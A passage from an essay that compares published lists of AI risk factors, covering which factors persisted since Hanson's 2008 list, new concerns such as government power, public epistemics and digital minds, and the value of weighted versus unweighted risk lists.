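| *The Main Sources of AI Risk*, 2019 | What has to go right? | Brainstorming | 35 | Yes, all dangers | No | Readers' objections |
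| Kilian and colleagues, 2022 | How do conditions combine? | Morphological analysis and survey | 14 | Yes | Ratings | Expert opinion |
| *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, 2022 | Why do experts disagree? | Causal map | 6 parts | Yes | Optional | Literature and experts |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, 2025 | What must people decide quickly? | Historical comparison | Several | Dangers and opportunities | No | Thought experiments |
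| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | What might slow AI down? | Review of research | 7 | For speed, not safety | No | Past trends, in part |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026 | Which risks are worst? | Delphi survey | 10 areas of harm | Yes | Yes | Expert opinion |

Most of these checks compare opinions with other opinions. Researchers could eventually do a harder check on the Delphi study by comparing its forecasts with events, because its experts gave probabilities of catastrophe for 2025 to 2030. But if the experts gave a catastrophe a 5% chance and none happened, we would learn very little about whether they were right.

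### What stayed, what went and what is new

Most of the later lists include competition between developers, whether they call it a race, an arms race or competitive pressure. The speed of progress and the number of actors with powerful AI also come up repeatedly. Two of Hanson's factors appear under other names, with information leaks now part of diffusion and lumpy design part of the question of whether progress comes in sudden jumps.

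Hanson's commercial factors appear much less often in the later lists, which have little about firms that own shares in each other, products that suit different niches, customers who care about quality, or network effects. The lists focus mostly on catastrophes and governments, so the factors that determine market share may have seemed unimportant. Neglecting them seems a mistake now that the leading developers are companies with customers, suppliers and shareholders. A competition authority can also measure cross-ownership and act on it, unlike many of the newer factors.

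Later writers discuss governments far more than Hanson did in 2008, when he mentioned them mainly as a source of antitrust law and legal barriers. They treat governments as competitors, regulators and, in Forethought's list, possible dictatorships that AI could strengthen.

Another important addition is public epistemics, a society's ability to find out what is true and act on it. It affects many other factors. For example, voters who can't agree on whether an AI accident happened are unlikely to support a treaty to prevent the next one.

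The status of digital minds was a question about cruelty in Dai's list, but it has since become a question about institutions too. If a country gives every digital mind a vote, a company that can copy a mind a million times could win an election. If digital minds have no rights at all, their owners may be free to mistreat them in enormous numbers. People will therefore have to decide what counts as one digital person before they can decide what rights that person should have.

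### What a list without weights is good for

The main criticism of these lists, including Dai's list of 35 things to worry about, is that they don't help readers choose which to work on first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* makes this case in its abstract, arguing that managing risk effectively requires setting priorities.

People also need to know how much each danger would shrink if they worked on it, which a survey of severity doesn't measure. Suppose one danger has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and another has a 3% chance. If $1 billion would reduce the first to 9.5% or the second to 1%, spending it on the second would lower the chance of disaster four times as much.

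Defenders of unweighted lists can answer that the lists are meant to stop people from forgetting things. A pilot's checklist doesn't rank the fuel above the flaps, because the pilot has to check both. Leaving items unranked works well for a short list of quick checks, but nobody can give full attention to 35 dangers at once.

It is also hard to know whether a list is complete. One of Dai's readers suggested adding an entry for "something we haven't thought of", which has the same limits as Muehlhauser's "other" branch. Comparing lists can give a rough idea of how much is missing. Suppose two people independently list 20 and 25 dangers, and ten are on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's dangers, so perhaps that person found half of all dangers, which would make about 50 in total. The two lists cover 35 of these, so about 15 are missing from both. Biologists estimate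 fish populations in much the same way. However, the people who wrote these lists have read each other's work, so they tend to include and miss the same dangers, and such an estimate would probably be too low.
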